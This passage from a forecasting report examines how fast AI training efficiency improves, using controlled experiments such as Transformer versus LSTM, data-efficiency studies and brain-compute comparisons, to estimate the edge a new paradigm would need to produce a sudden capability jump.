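- Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than 1.5 in total.
- Techniques they did not test, including newer training algorithms, might give another 2.

Byrnes sorts the remaining progress into four categories. The first is inventions that let models handle much longer documents. These are valuable, but their benefit is hard to express as a multiple. The second is fitting software to particular chips. This can make it much more efficient than a careless first version, but the gain is limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. The third is better data. The fourth is changes such as reinforcement learning, which Byrnes considers important but not really a gain in efficiency.

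On this account, the eight-month halving time comes mostly from the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs as developers scaled it up, an effect that Gundlach and colleagues had measured. A commenter objected that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from the same years, so their method should be able to separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. The commenter conceded that newer models tend to be bigger, which makes the separation very noisy.

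Byrnes also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Amodei said developers regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Fourfold annual progress would multiply to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds absurd. Byrnes explains the high estimate partly by double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a problem, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. If the company counts the repair as a 1.5-fold gain in methods and also counts every new chip as extra compute, it has counted the same gain twice.

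Commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes replied that early researchers should have had more easy improvements to find, so a large recent speed-up would be surprising. One answer is that more people are now looking for improvements. By late 2026, there was also direct evidence that AI itself was causing a speed-up.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a third commonly quoted figure, about threefold a year, based on prices for using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes accepts the figure but attributes most of it to better distillation from ever stronger models. It concerns the cost of running a finished model rather than training one, so it should not be included in the incumbent rate for training.

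#### The nanochat check

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training program, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The $73 pays for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's original 2019 run cost roughly $43,000. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months, which at first seems to support the faster estimates.

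Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from a carefully filtered collection of educational text. Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100, which works out to a little over 1.9 times a year. Better learning methods alone account for about 1.26 times a year.

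The total is well supported, but the breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes presents it as one. The breakdown shows that 30% a year is compatible with the evidence, but it doesn't rule out much higher rates. Measurements on a GPT-2-sized model would also leave out improvements that help only in large training runs, as well as most of what reinforcement learning can do.

#### The replies

Several commenters thought the core category was too narrow. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited one of them, a training algorithm called Muon, with a factor of 2 by itself. Partly because of this criticism, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10. A coauthor of the Gundlach paper replied that it had only set out to explain progress up to 2023, not later inventions.

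The same critic gave evidence that supports one part of the argument. In published training runs from 2019 to 2025, chips ran at 30% to 55% of their theoretical speed, with no dramatic improvement. Fitting software to hardware has mostly served to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

The critic also compared three families of models from 2021 and 2023. Google DeepMind's Gopher, the oldest, reached the same score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and the critic took this to show better methods. Byrnes pointed instead to the data, because Gopher's developers had about twenty times as much text from books. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the model families differed in both data and methods.

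Another commenter questioned whether anyone can separate gains from data and gains from algorithms. A developer can make a smaller model match a larger one by adding reinforcement learning, which looks like an efficiency gain by the usual definition. The practice problems used in that training are data, but they would be useless without the learning method. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, generated all its own data, and most people would credit the algorithm for its skill.

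The narrow estimate could be right, but a new paradigm has to catch up with models that benefit from every kind of improvement, including proprietary data and reinforcement learning. Growth of 30% a year is therefore plausible for one component of progress but too low for the whole. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, is mainly interested in that component because of what it implies about how quickly people exhaust the improvements to a new learning method.

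### Why it matters whether the gains come from data

A developer with a new learning method might be able to train it on the same data. Filtered text is easy to reuse, and programming problems with automatic scoring should also suit many other kinds of learner. If so, the new method would benefit from years of earlier work on data from the start, and from new data as it scales up.

But Byrnes expects a future paradigm that does not get its abilities from training data as language models do, so better data would hardly help it. An outside group may also be unable to buy the equivalent of the data and practice environments that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI reports that the two companies spend billions of dollars on them.

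Being able to use new data can greatly reduce the edge a new approach needs. Suppose that each year training runs grow fivefold and established methods improve tenfold, with half of that improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, coming from data. A new approach takes two years to scale up, during which its own learning methods don't improve. For a two-year jump, it needs about a 25,000-fold edge if it can use all the new data and a 250,000-fold edge if it can use none. These figures again come from simple arithmetic, not a published estimate.

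Gains from data may also be concentrated in certain tasks. Developers pay for data on tasks they want to sell or that appear in benchmarks, so progress on other tasks could be slower than the average. A rival approach that learns unfamiliar tasks well might therefore catch up more easily on those tasks than benchmark scores suggest.

### How much the required edge changes

The next table shows how the disagreement affects the size of a jump. The figures are this report's own calculations, which assume that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and that both approaches' methods improve equally fast.

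| Yearly gain from methods | Whose estimate | Edge worth two years of progress | What an edge of 1,000 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes, core learning methods only | 42 | 3.7 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 225 | 2.6 years |
| 4 times | Amodei | 400 | 2.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2,500 | 1.8 years |

Across the table, the edge needed for a two-year jump varies 60-fold, but the years of progress a given edge corresponds to vary only by a factor of about two. It is therefore fairly safe to convert an estimate of a new method's edge into years, but much harder to name the minimum edge that would count as a jump.

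If the newcomer's methods do not improve during a two-year scale-up, the range widens, and the edge needed for a two-year jump runs from about 70 in the top row to 250,000 in the bottom row.

### The rate in 2026

Progress under the established approach appears to have sped up. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the index became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Points on the index are not multiples of compute, so this estimate does not give the rate of progress in effective compute.

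More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR judged that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling comes on top of the 2024 acceleration. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

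Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires roughly doubled progress with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached that threshold.

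If doubled progress means twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute each year, 20-fold annual growth becomes 400-fold. A 400-fold edge then equals one year of progress instead of two. At the ends of METR's range, it equals about a year and a half or eight months. But AI researchers might also speed up a new paradigm's development, which would offset some of this effect.

#### Perplexity as a yardstick

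On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss is measured after a model is trained to predict text and before reinforcement learning. He proposed it as a shared measure of progress for the industry. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Effective compute did not necessarily grow seven times as fast, because converting loss into compute requires the scaling curve, and OpenAI's figures come from a small set of its own program code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact.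 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but unlikely.

Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it does not capture reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 despite having a lower loss.

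In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress pretraining loss does not capture. Ivanov used the pretraining loss and release date of 19 open reasoning models to predict their scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which it may not, estimating the established approach's rate of improvement from loss alone misses about half of recent progress.

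gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* for a less dramatic explanation of OpenAI's sudden improvement, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the established approach has just produced something like a jump without any new paradigm, and the steep line through 2026 will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A rival paradigm would seem to need a much smaller edge if compared with OpenAI's slow years than if compared with 2026, though neither period is necessarily typical of what comes next.

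## Controlled experiments: how large the edges of new methods have been

It is hard to tell from released models what any single method contributed, because the models also differ in data, size, tuning and developer. An experimenter can instead train one model with an old method and another with a new one on the same text, and compare how much compute each needs. Nearly all of these experiments are tiny, because hardly anyone will pay for a frontier-sized run of a method they expect to do worse.

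### The Transformer against the LSTM

The most useful test case is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before, while a Transformer has direct access to all the earlier text. Both learn by predicting text, so this was a smaller change than the new paradigm Byrnes expects, but it is the largest design change that anyone has measured carefully.

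Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same public collection of web text, split into the same tokens (words or pieces of words). The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the LSTMs had up to about 20 million. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and used the results to set the learning rate in the full runs. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

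Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a fair chance. They tested a two-layer version, which did worse at every size. They also removed dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and was part of the best older recipes. Removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If they had copied the old recipe, they would have measured a much bigger edge for the Transformer.

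At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the compute available in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77 times less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) quotes these three figures as 6, 28 and 91, from an earlier version of the paper. The differences are small compared with the other uncertainties.

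The same invention has an edge of 7.9 at one scale of comparison and 77 at another. If the established approach improves 20-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, the first edge equals about eight months of progress and the second almost a year and a half.

Ho and colleagues used a different approach and got a result at the low end of this range. They took their statistical model of published results, which included 103 Transformers and 127 models of other designs, and added a parameter for how much being a Transformer lowers the loss. They estimated the reduction at 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, that small reduction is equivalent to a 7.2-fold edge, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They describe this as nearly two years of progress in methods alone. When methods and bigger training runs together produce a 20-fold gain per year, a 7.2-fold edge equals eight months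 of progress.

Their estimate hardly changes with scale, going from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. This follows from the formula, which lowers the Transformer's whole curve by a fixed proportion and gives both kinds of model the same exponents, so a growing edge could not show up in it. The two studies therefore do not really contradict each other, and the experiment is the better guide to whether the edge grows.

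Both estimates may be too low for long documents. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, where looking far back in the text can't help much, and Ho and colleagues did not control for length. An older comparison on English-to-French translation, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, but that figure includes three years of other improvements.

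### How an edge grows with compute

The Transformer's edge grows because its scaling curve is steeper. Call the part of the loss above the floor the reducible loss, and suppose that it follows a power law for each method:

old method: reducible loss = a × C^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = b × C^(−β)

Here a and b set the heights of the curves (they are not the yearly rates in the model of the race), and α and β set how steep they are. Train the new method with compute C. To match it, the old method needs some larger amount C′, where

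a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the edge:

edge = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The edge grows with compute if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller. If it shrinks, a method that does better than the existing one in laboratory experiments will eventually do worse as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. That makes β/α − 1 about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its edge by about 2.4. Compute increases by many factors of ten between an academic test and the frontier. If a future method had the same advantage in slope over today's best methods but only tied with them in a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have an edge of about 2,400 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. That edge is equal to 2.6 years of growth at 20-fold a year.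 (This conversion and the next are this report's own arithmetic.)

A steeper curve also makes later progress faster. Growing training runs fivefold a year would improve capability about as much as growing them ninefold a year under the old method.

When an edge varies with compute, its size also depends on which method's compute it is measured from. The function f(C) that Gundlach and colleagues use starts from the old method's compute, whereas the formula above starts from the new method's. The two agree if the edge is constant, but they differ greatly with the fitted curves. A Transformer could match an LSTM trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with about 7,000 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 200,000 times more compute to match a Transformer trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger number is the relevant one for a jump, because the new approach ends up on the largest computers.

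Neither number is very reliable, because both extend a line more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the experiment. The line fits the experiment's data very well, but that is little evidence of its direction so far outside them. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. They estimate that the total gain from all the methods they studied, at 2023 levels of compute, is 3,360. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the curve's height constant fixed, which also changes the losses within the experiment, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

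The range from 485 to 35,860 is wide, but at 20-fold a year it corresponds to only about two to three and a half years of progress.

Steeper curves also seem to be rare. An earlier study of speech data found a steeper curve for the Transformer too, but work on translation found little difference between the exponents of Transformers and partly LSTM-based designs. Most of the other changes researchers have tested, including new training algorithms, lower the curve without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093.

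### An error that small experiments could not show

One large gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a recipe for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. A developer following it with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model named Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the original experiments, a miscount of parameters and a badly set warm-up phase in training.

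Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated how much compute the old recipe wastes. Their result is a function of compute, and evaluating it gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 7× at 10²³. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain at 2× to 4× for the frontier models of their time.

So a careful group comparing the two recipes at 10²⁰ FLOP, a large amount of compute for a university, would have found a difference of a fifth and might have dismissed it as noise. If the established approach contains a similar mistake today, a rival paradigm could appear to have a large edge at full scale, but most of that edge would disappear as soon as somebody corrected the mistake.

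### Small improvements that do not multiply

Effective compute is based on the assumption that gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and putting back older components one at a time.

The gains were mostly small. A newer function inside the network's units improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44, and rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it by 1.87. Changing the schedule by which the learning rate falls improved it by less than 1.05. The training algorithm AdamW beat its simpler predecessor by a factor of 1.67 once the predecessor was run with settings that suited it. The older algorithm had done terribly with large batches of text, and researchers had long taken that for an inherent weakness.

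They then put back four old components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured a 1.33-fold difference. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7-fold and they measured 7.9-fold. They explain the gap by comparing models to cars. A Model T engine might work far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

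These numbers may overstate the effect. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many sizes, but a footnote gives 2.7 for the same change when individual training runs are compared, which would make the gap from 3.55 much smaller.

Still, multiplying together the gains from a new paradigm's individual improvements will probably overestimate its edge. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an improvement generally report larger gains than later comparisons by other people. The inventors of the next paradigm will probably be the first to measure its edge, so the first estimate may be too high for this reason as well.

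### Three answers for mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, are a good test of how well researchers can measure an efficiency edge, because the designs are public and many groups have studied them. Three estimates put the reduction in training compute at factors of 2, 7 and 20.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models themselves, because such models are hard to train at small scale. Instead, they estimated a gain of at most 2x from the literature. In one of the comparisons behind that figure, an ordinary network with twice the compute clearly beat the mixture-of-experts model, which implies a gain well below 2x. Forethought cites two scaling studies that disagree. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute, so the second implies a gain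 of more than 20x at 10²² FLOP, which contradicts the first.

Tuning may be part of the explanation. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an article explaining the Gundlach paper, argued that many comparisons are unfair to mixture-of-experts. For the same compute, the two designs need very different amounts of text per active parameter, so using the same ratio for both handicaps at least one of them. The number of experts also matters. The review behind the factor of 2 held it constant, and the latest version of the paper says that newer ways of increasing it may bring gains that grow with scale.

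At 20-fold a year, the three estimates equal three months, eight months and a year of progress. Byrnes also uses the lowest estimate to argue that progress is slow. If the true factor were 20 instead of 2, the total in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* would be about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

This is a tenfold disagreement about a technique that leading developers use every day. An early figure for an unfamiliar paradigm could easily be off by more if it comes from a single group that tuned its own method more carefully than the competing ones.

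### Worth more later, but harder to miss

Forethought argues that if a method's edge grows with compute, a method that would improve efficiency by a factor of 3 today might improve it by a factor of 100 if people found it years later, when training runs are larger. But the larger edge would also make the method easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, Forethought suggests, even an awful implementation would beat the LSTM by perhaps 100 times instead of 1,000, and researchers wouldn't need good taste to see that it was better.

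Discovering a steeper method late would cause a larger jump than small tests suggest. On the fitted curves, a Transformer discovered today would arrive with an edge worth about four years of progress. But a late discovery becomes less likely as the edge grows, because even a clumsy attempt would reveal it. People found the Transformer when its edge was around 77, and the rest of its advantage arrived gradually as developers paid for bigger runs. From outside, this looked like steady algorithmic progress. The Transformer's growing edge did not produce a growing jump, though how long it took to spread is a separate matter.

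A method's advantage could stay hidden if it appears only at scales larger than outsiders can afford. Academic groups would drop the method. The few companies with enough compute to see the advantage are the ones that already lead, and they would presumably use it themselves, so capability could jump without a newcomer being involved. A method that works only once several other inventions are in place could also stay hidden, because a crude attempt at one piece would show no benefit.

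The argument also applies to attempts to control AI progress. Forethought discusses a proposal, *AI 2040*, to let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing research into methods. Over that period, an undiscovered method with the Transformer's advantage in slope would become about 200 times more valuable. The policy would therefore make the potential jump larger and easier to trigger. Limits on compute look better on this argument, because a method with a steeper slope needs large runs to show its advantage.

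Forethought is less sure what this means for the speed of future research. If most past gains depended on growing compute, progress in methods at a fixed amount of compute has been slower than people thought, and AI researchers stuck with the same chips would make less progress. But each increase in compute may also give an advantage to methods that had none before. Nobody knows how much the next such methods will add, so the past rate may be a poor guide.

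Some edges shrink as training runs get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones. A new paradigm could also lose its edge at larger scales, especially if its early success comes from built-in assumptions that a large model would learn anyway.

### When an edge in data becomes an edge in compute

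Many hopes for a new paradigm concern data rather than compute. People learn from far less text than language models do, and a method that shared this ability might need little text. How much compute such an edge is equivalent to depends on whether data or compute runs out first.

The Chinchilla formula shows why. It splits the reducible loss into one part caused by the model being too small and another caused by the text being too short:

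loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss floor. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Here α and β are the exponents for model size and data, not for two rival methods. Training compute is about 6 × N × D.

Suppose a new method learns as much from D tokens as the old one learns from k × D, using the same compute per token. Its loss then follows the old formula with kD in place of D. While text is plentiful, the developer chooses N and D to get the lowest loss for a given compute C. Multiplying the constraint 6 × N × D = C by k gives 6 × N × kD = kC, which is the constraint the old method faces with k times the compute. A k-fold edge in data therefore equals a k-fold edge in compute. If the new method takes m times as much compute per token, its edge in compute is only k/m.

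If the text runs out, the old method's loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. The new method's limit is lower, at E + B/(kD)^β. Once the new method's loss drops below the old method's limit, no amount of compute lets the old method match it.

The table shows this for a tenfold edge in data when both methods have ten trillion tokens and use each at most once. The figures are this report's calculations from the published constants.

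| Compute used by the new method (FLOP) | Times more compute the old method needs |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5 × 10²³ | 10 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 23 |
| 10²⁵ | 66 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 |
| Above about 2.6 × 10²⁵ | No amount is enough |

Between 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method's edge jumps from about 1.4 years of progress to infinity because the old method stops improving. The new method itself does not change over this range.

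Developers can train on each token more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit faded quickly. If both methods can make four passes without any loss, the wall moves up to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still below Grok 4's training run. Developers can also use text written by other models, and reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own experience. Because these options make the wall less of a hard limit and the real supply of usable text is uncertain, the table is not a forecast for 2026.

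The Chinchilla formula is less reliable in this regime. It implies that having less text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, making as many passes over the text as helped. They found that having less text raises the loss of large models more. If that pattern holds at the frontier, an edge in data would help the largest models even more than the table implies.

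### What better use of limited text has achieved

The established approach is also becoming more data-efficient. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while training compute grows fourfold.

The ordinary recipe soon stopped benefiting from extra compute. With too many passes over the text, or too many parameters, the model memorized its training text and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this mainly by raising weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. Then they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

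With better weight decay, a single model could match the ordinary recipe trained on 2.29 times as much text. Ensembling raised the gain to 5.17 times. Both figures are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the second also assumes an ensemble of infinitely many models. The best models actually trained achieved gains of 2.09 and 3.75 times. Repeating the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave nearly equal scaling exponents for all three recipes, so this gain looks roughly constant with scale, unlike the Transformer's.

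In a separate test, the researchers reported a larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models scored slightly higher on average than a single model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from ordinary tuning. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised the single model's average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the ensemble raised it to 40.6%.

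In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters on just 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of the model during training, taught each one partly from the version before it, and fitted weights for combining their predictions. With 256 passes over the text, this method was about 12 times as data-efficient as the reference recipe. With 960 passes, it was 12.9 times as data-efficient measured by loss and 16 times measured by average score on three simple benchmarks.

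The reference recipe was weak, though. A plain ensemble of eight models already reached a factor of about 10 with the same 256 passes, so the new techniques added a factor of only about 1.2. Making 256 passes over 100 million tokens takes as much processing as one pass over 25.6 billion fresh tokens. The method uses more compute to save data, which makes sense only when data has run out. When compute is the limit, k/m is far below 1 and the method is a disadvantage.

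An ensemble can outperform a single larger model given the same data and compute. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, compared four models with a single model of twice the width, using the same 100 million tokens and the same compute, and the four did clearly better. In their runs, a single model began to get worse after roughly 9 to 14 passes over the data, and averaging the models delayed this.

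The experiment by Xu and colleagues most relevant to new paradigms tested diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. Two earlier studies had reported that these models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When they gave both methods strong weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the ordinary model to 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are roughly level. Hiding words still helped when added to ordinary training, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

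An apparent new paradigm can turn into a tweak to the established approach. Here, the rival exposed a weakness in the established recipe, and researchers added the fix to that recipe within a few experiments. A new method that was 100 times as data-efficient as the usual recipe would be about 20 times as data-efficient as the best recipe that Kim and colleagues extrapolated. If leading developers already do something similar in private, outsiders' comparisons overstate every rival's edge.

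### Loss, useful ability and methods nobody has tried

Almost all of these edges are in predicting text, and a gain there may not bring a proportional gain in useful work. Mandal and colleagues found a 16-fold average edge on benchmarks, with a spread from about 13 to 20. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, hiding words lowered the loss of their largest model by only 0.03, yet its score on one reading test rose by 10 points. The model improved on six of eight measures.

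Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, is even harder to test this way. Forethought knows of no study that measures how its edge changes with compute. Training can strengthen what a model did right only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, and very small models may never succeed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the size of the Transformer experiment, an experimenter might well conclude that reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems is worthless. A new paradigm that depends on some minimum level of competence would also look worthless at that scale.

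These methods also can't measure a system that doesn't predict text. Its developers would have to compare it with language models on tasks that both can do, and there may be no such tasks until the new system is already fairly capable. Forecasters would want scores from the early part of its scaling curve, but there may have been no way to score the system then.

The sample is also tiny and selective. Researchers measured the Transformer's edge because the Transformer had won. Most of the other changes they measured improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and one improved it by a factor of tens or thousands, depending on the scale. The experiments show that a design change can have a very large edge, but with one such case in about a decade, they can't show how often such changes will come, or whether a paradigm further from today's methods would have a larger edge than the Transformer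 did.

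## Comparisons with the human brain: how large an edge is possible

When the Transformer appeared, its edge over the LSTM was a factor of about 77. People who expect a much larger edge from the next paradigm mostly point to the human brain, which learns to speak, reason and do a job from far less text than a language model, and apparently with far less computation. Researchers estimate how much computing a brain does while a person grows up and compare that with a model's training compute, because nobody can train a brain and a Transformer on the same text and compare their losses.

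### Counting the brain's operations

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. The estimate Carlsmith takes most seriously is based on the number of signals passed between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between these cells, and each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

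Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A second method, which scales up from artificial networks that do part of the visual cortex's job, gives weak evidence that this range isn't much too low. But Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. The estimates also leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

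A brain learns as it runs, so multiplying its operations per second by the seconds in a childhood gives a lifetime's training compute. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second makes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Greenblatt's rough figure is half that, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Greenblatt expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years, which is consistent with the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Greenblatt saw the falling price as one reason to expect a new approach within ten years, because researchers can now afford many experiments that each use about as much compute as a human childhood.

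### The ratio to the largest training run

Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest that Epoch AI lists. But *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Dividing 10²⁷ by Greenblatt's 3 × 10²³ gives about 3,300, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. If the established approach's effective compute grows 20-fold a year, that is worth 2.7 years of progress. With Grok 4 instead, the ratio is 1,700 and the gain is two and a half years. If progress has doubled to 400-fold a year, 3,300 is worth only about sixteen months. (These conversions, like the others in this section, are this report's own arithmetic.)

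So an edge of 3,300 is well above the 400 needed for a two-year jump when both approaches' methods improve equally fast, but below the 6,300 a newcomer needs if its methods don't improve during a two-year scale-up.

The largest uncertainty is the brain estimate itself. The table uses twenty years of learning and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in twenty years | Ratio to the largest run | Years of progress at 20-fold a year |
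|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 160,000 | 4.0 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 16,000 | 3.2 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 1,600 | 2.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 16 | 0.9 |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | Below 1 | None |

Carlsmith's preferred range covers a factor of 10,000, which corresponds to between eleven months and four years. In the bottom row, which he considers unlikely, the brain uses more compute than any language model, so the comparison gives no reason to expect an edge in compute.

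### Words heard and words trained on

The gap in data looks larger, although the evidence for the human figure is weak. *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a post on a forum run by the brain-inspired AI company Numenta, assumes that a person hears one word a second for six hours a day. That is 21,600 words a day, 7.9 million a year, and about 160 million by the age of twenty. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 200 words a minute, would add about 50 million.

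Leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets, so this comparison uses the round figure of ten trillion tokens from the earlier example of running out of text. That is about 7.5 trillion words, roughly 35,000 times as many as a person hears and reads in twenty years.

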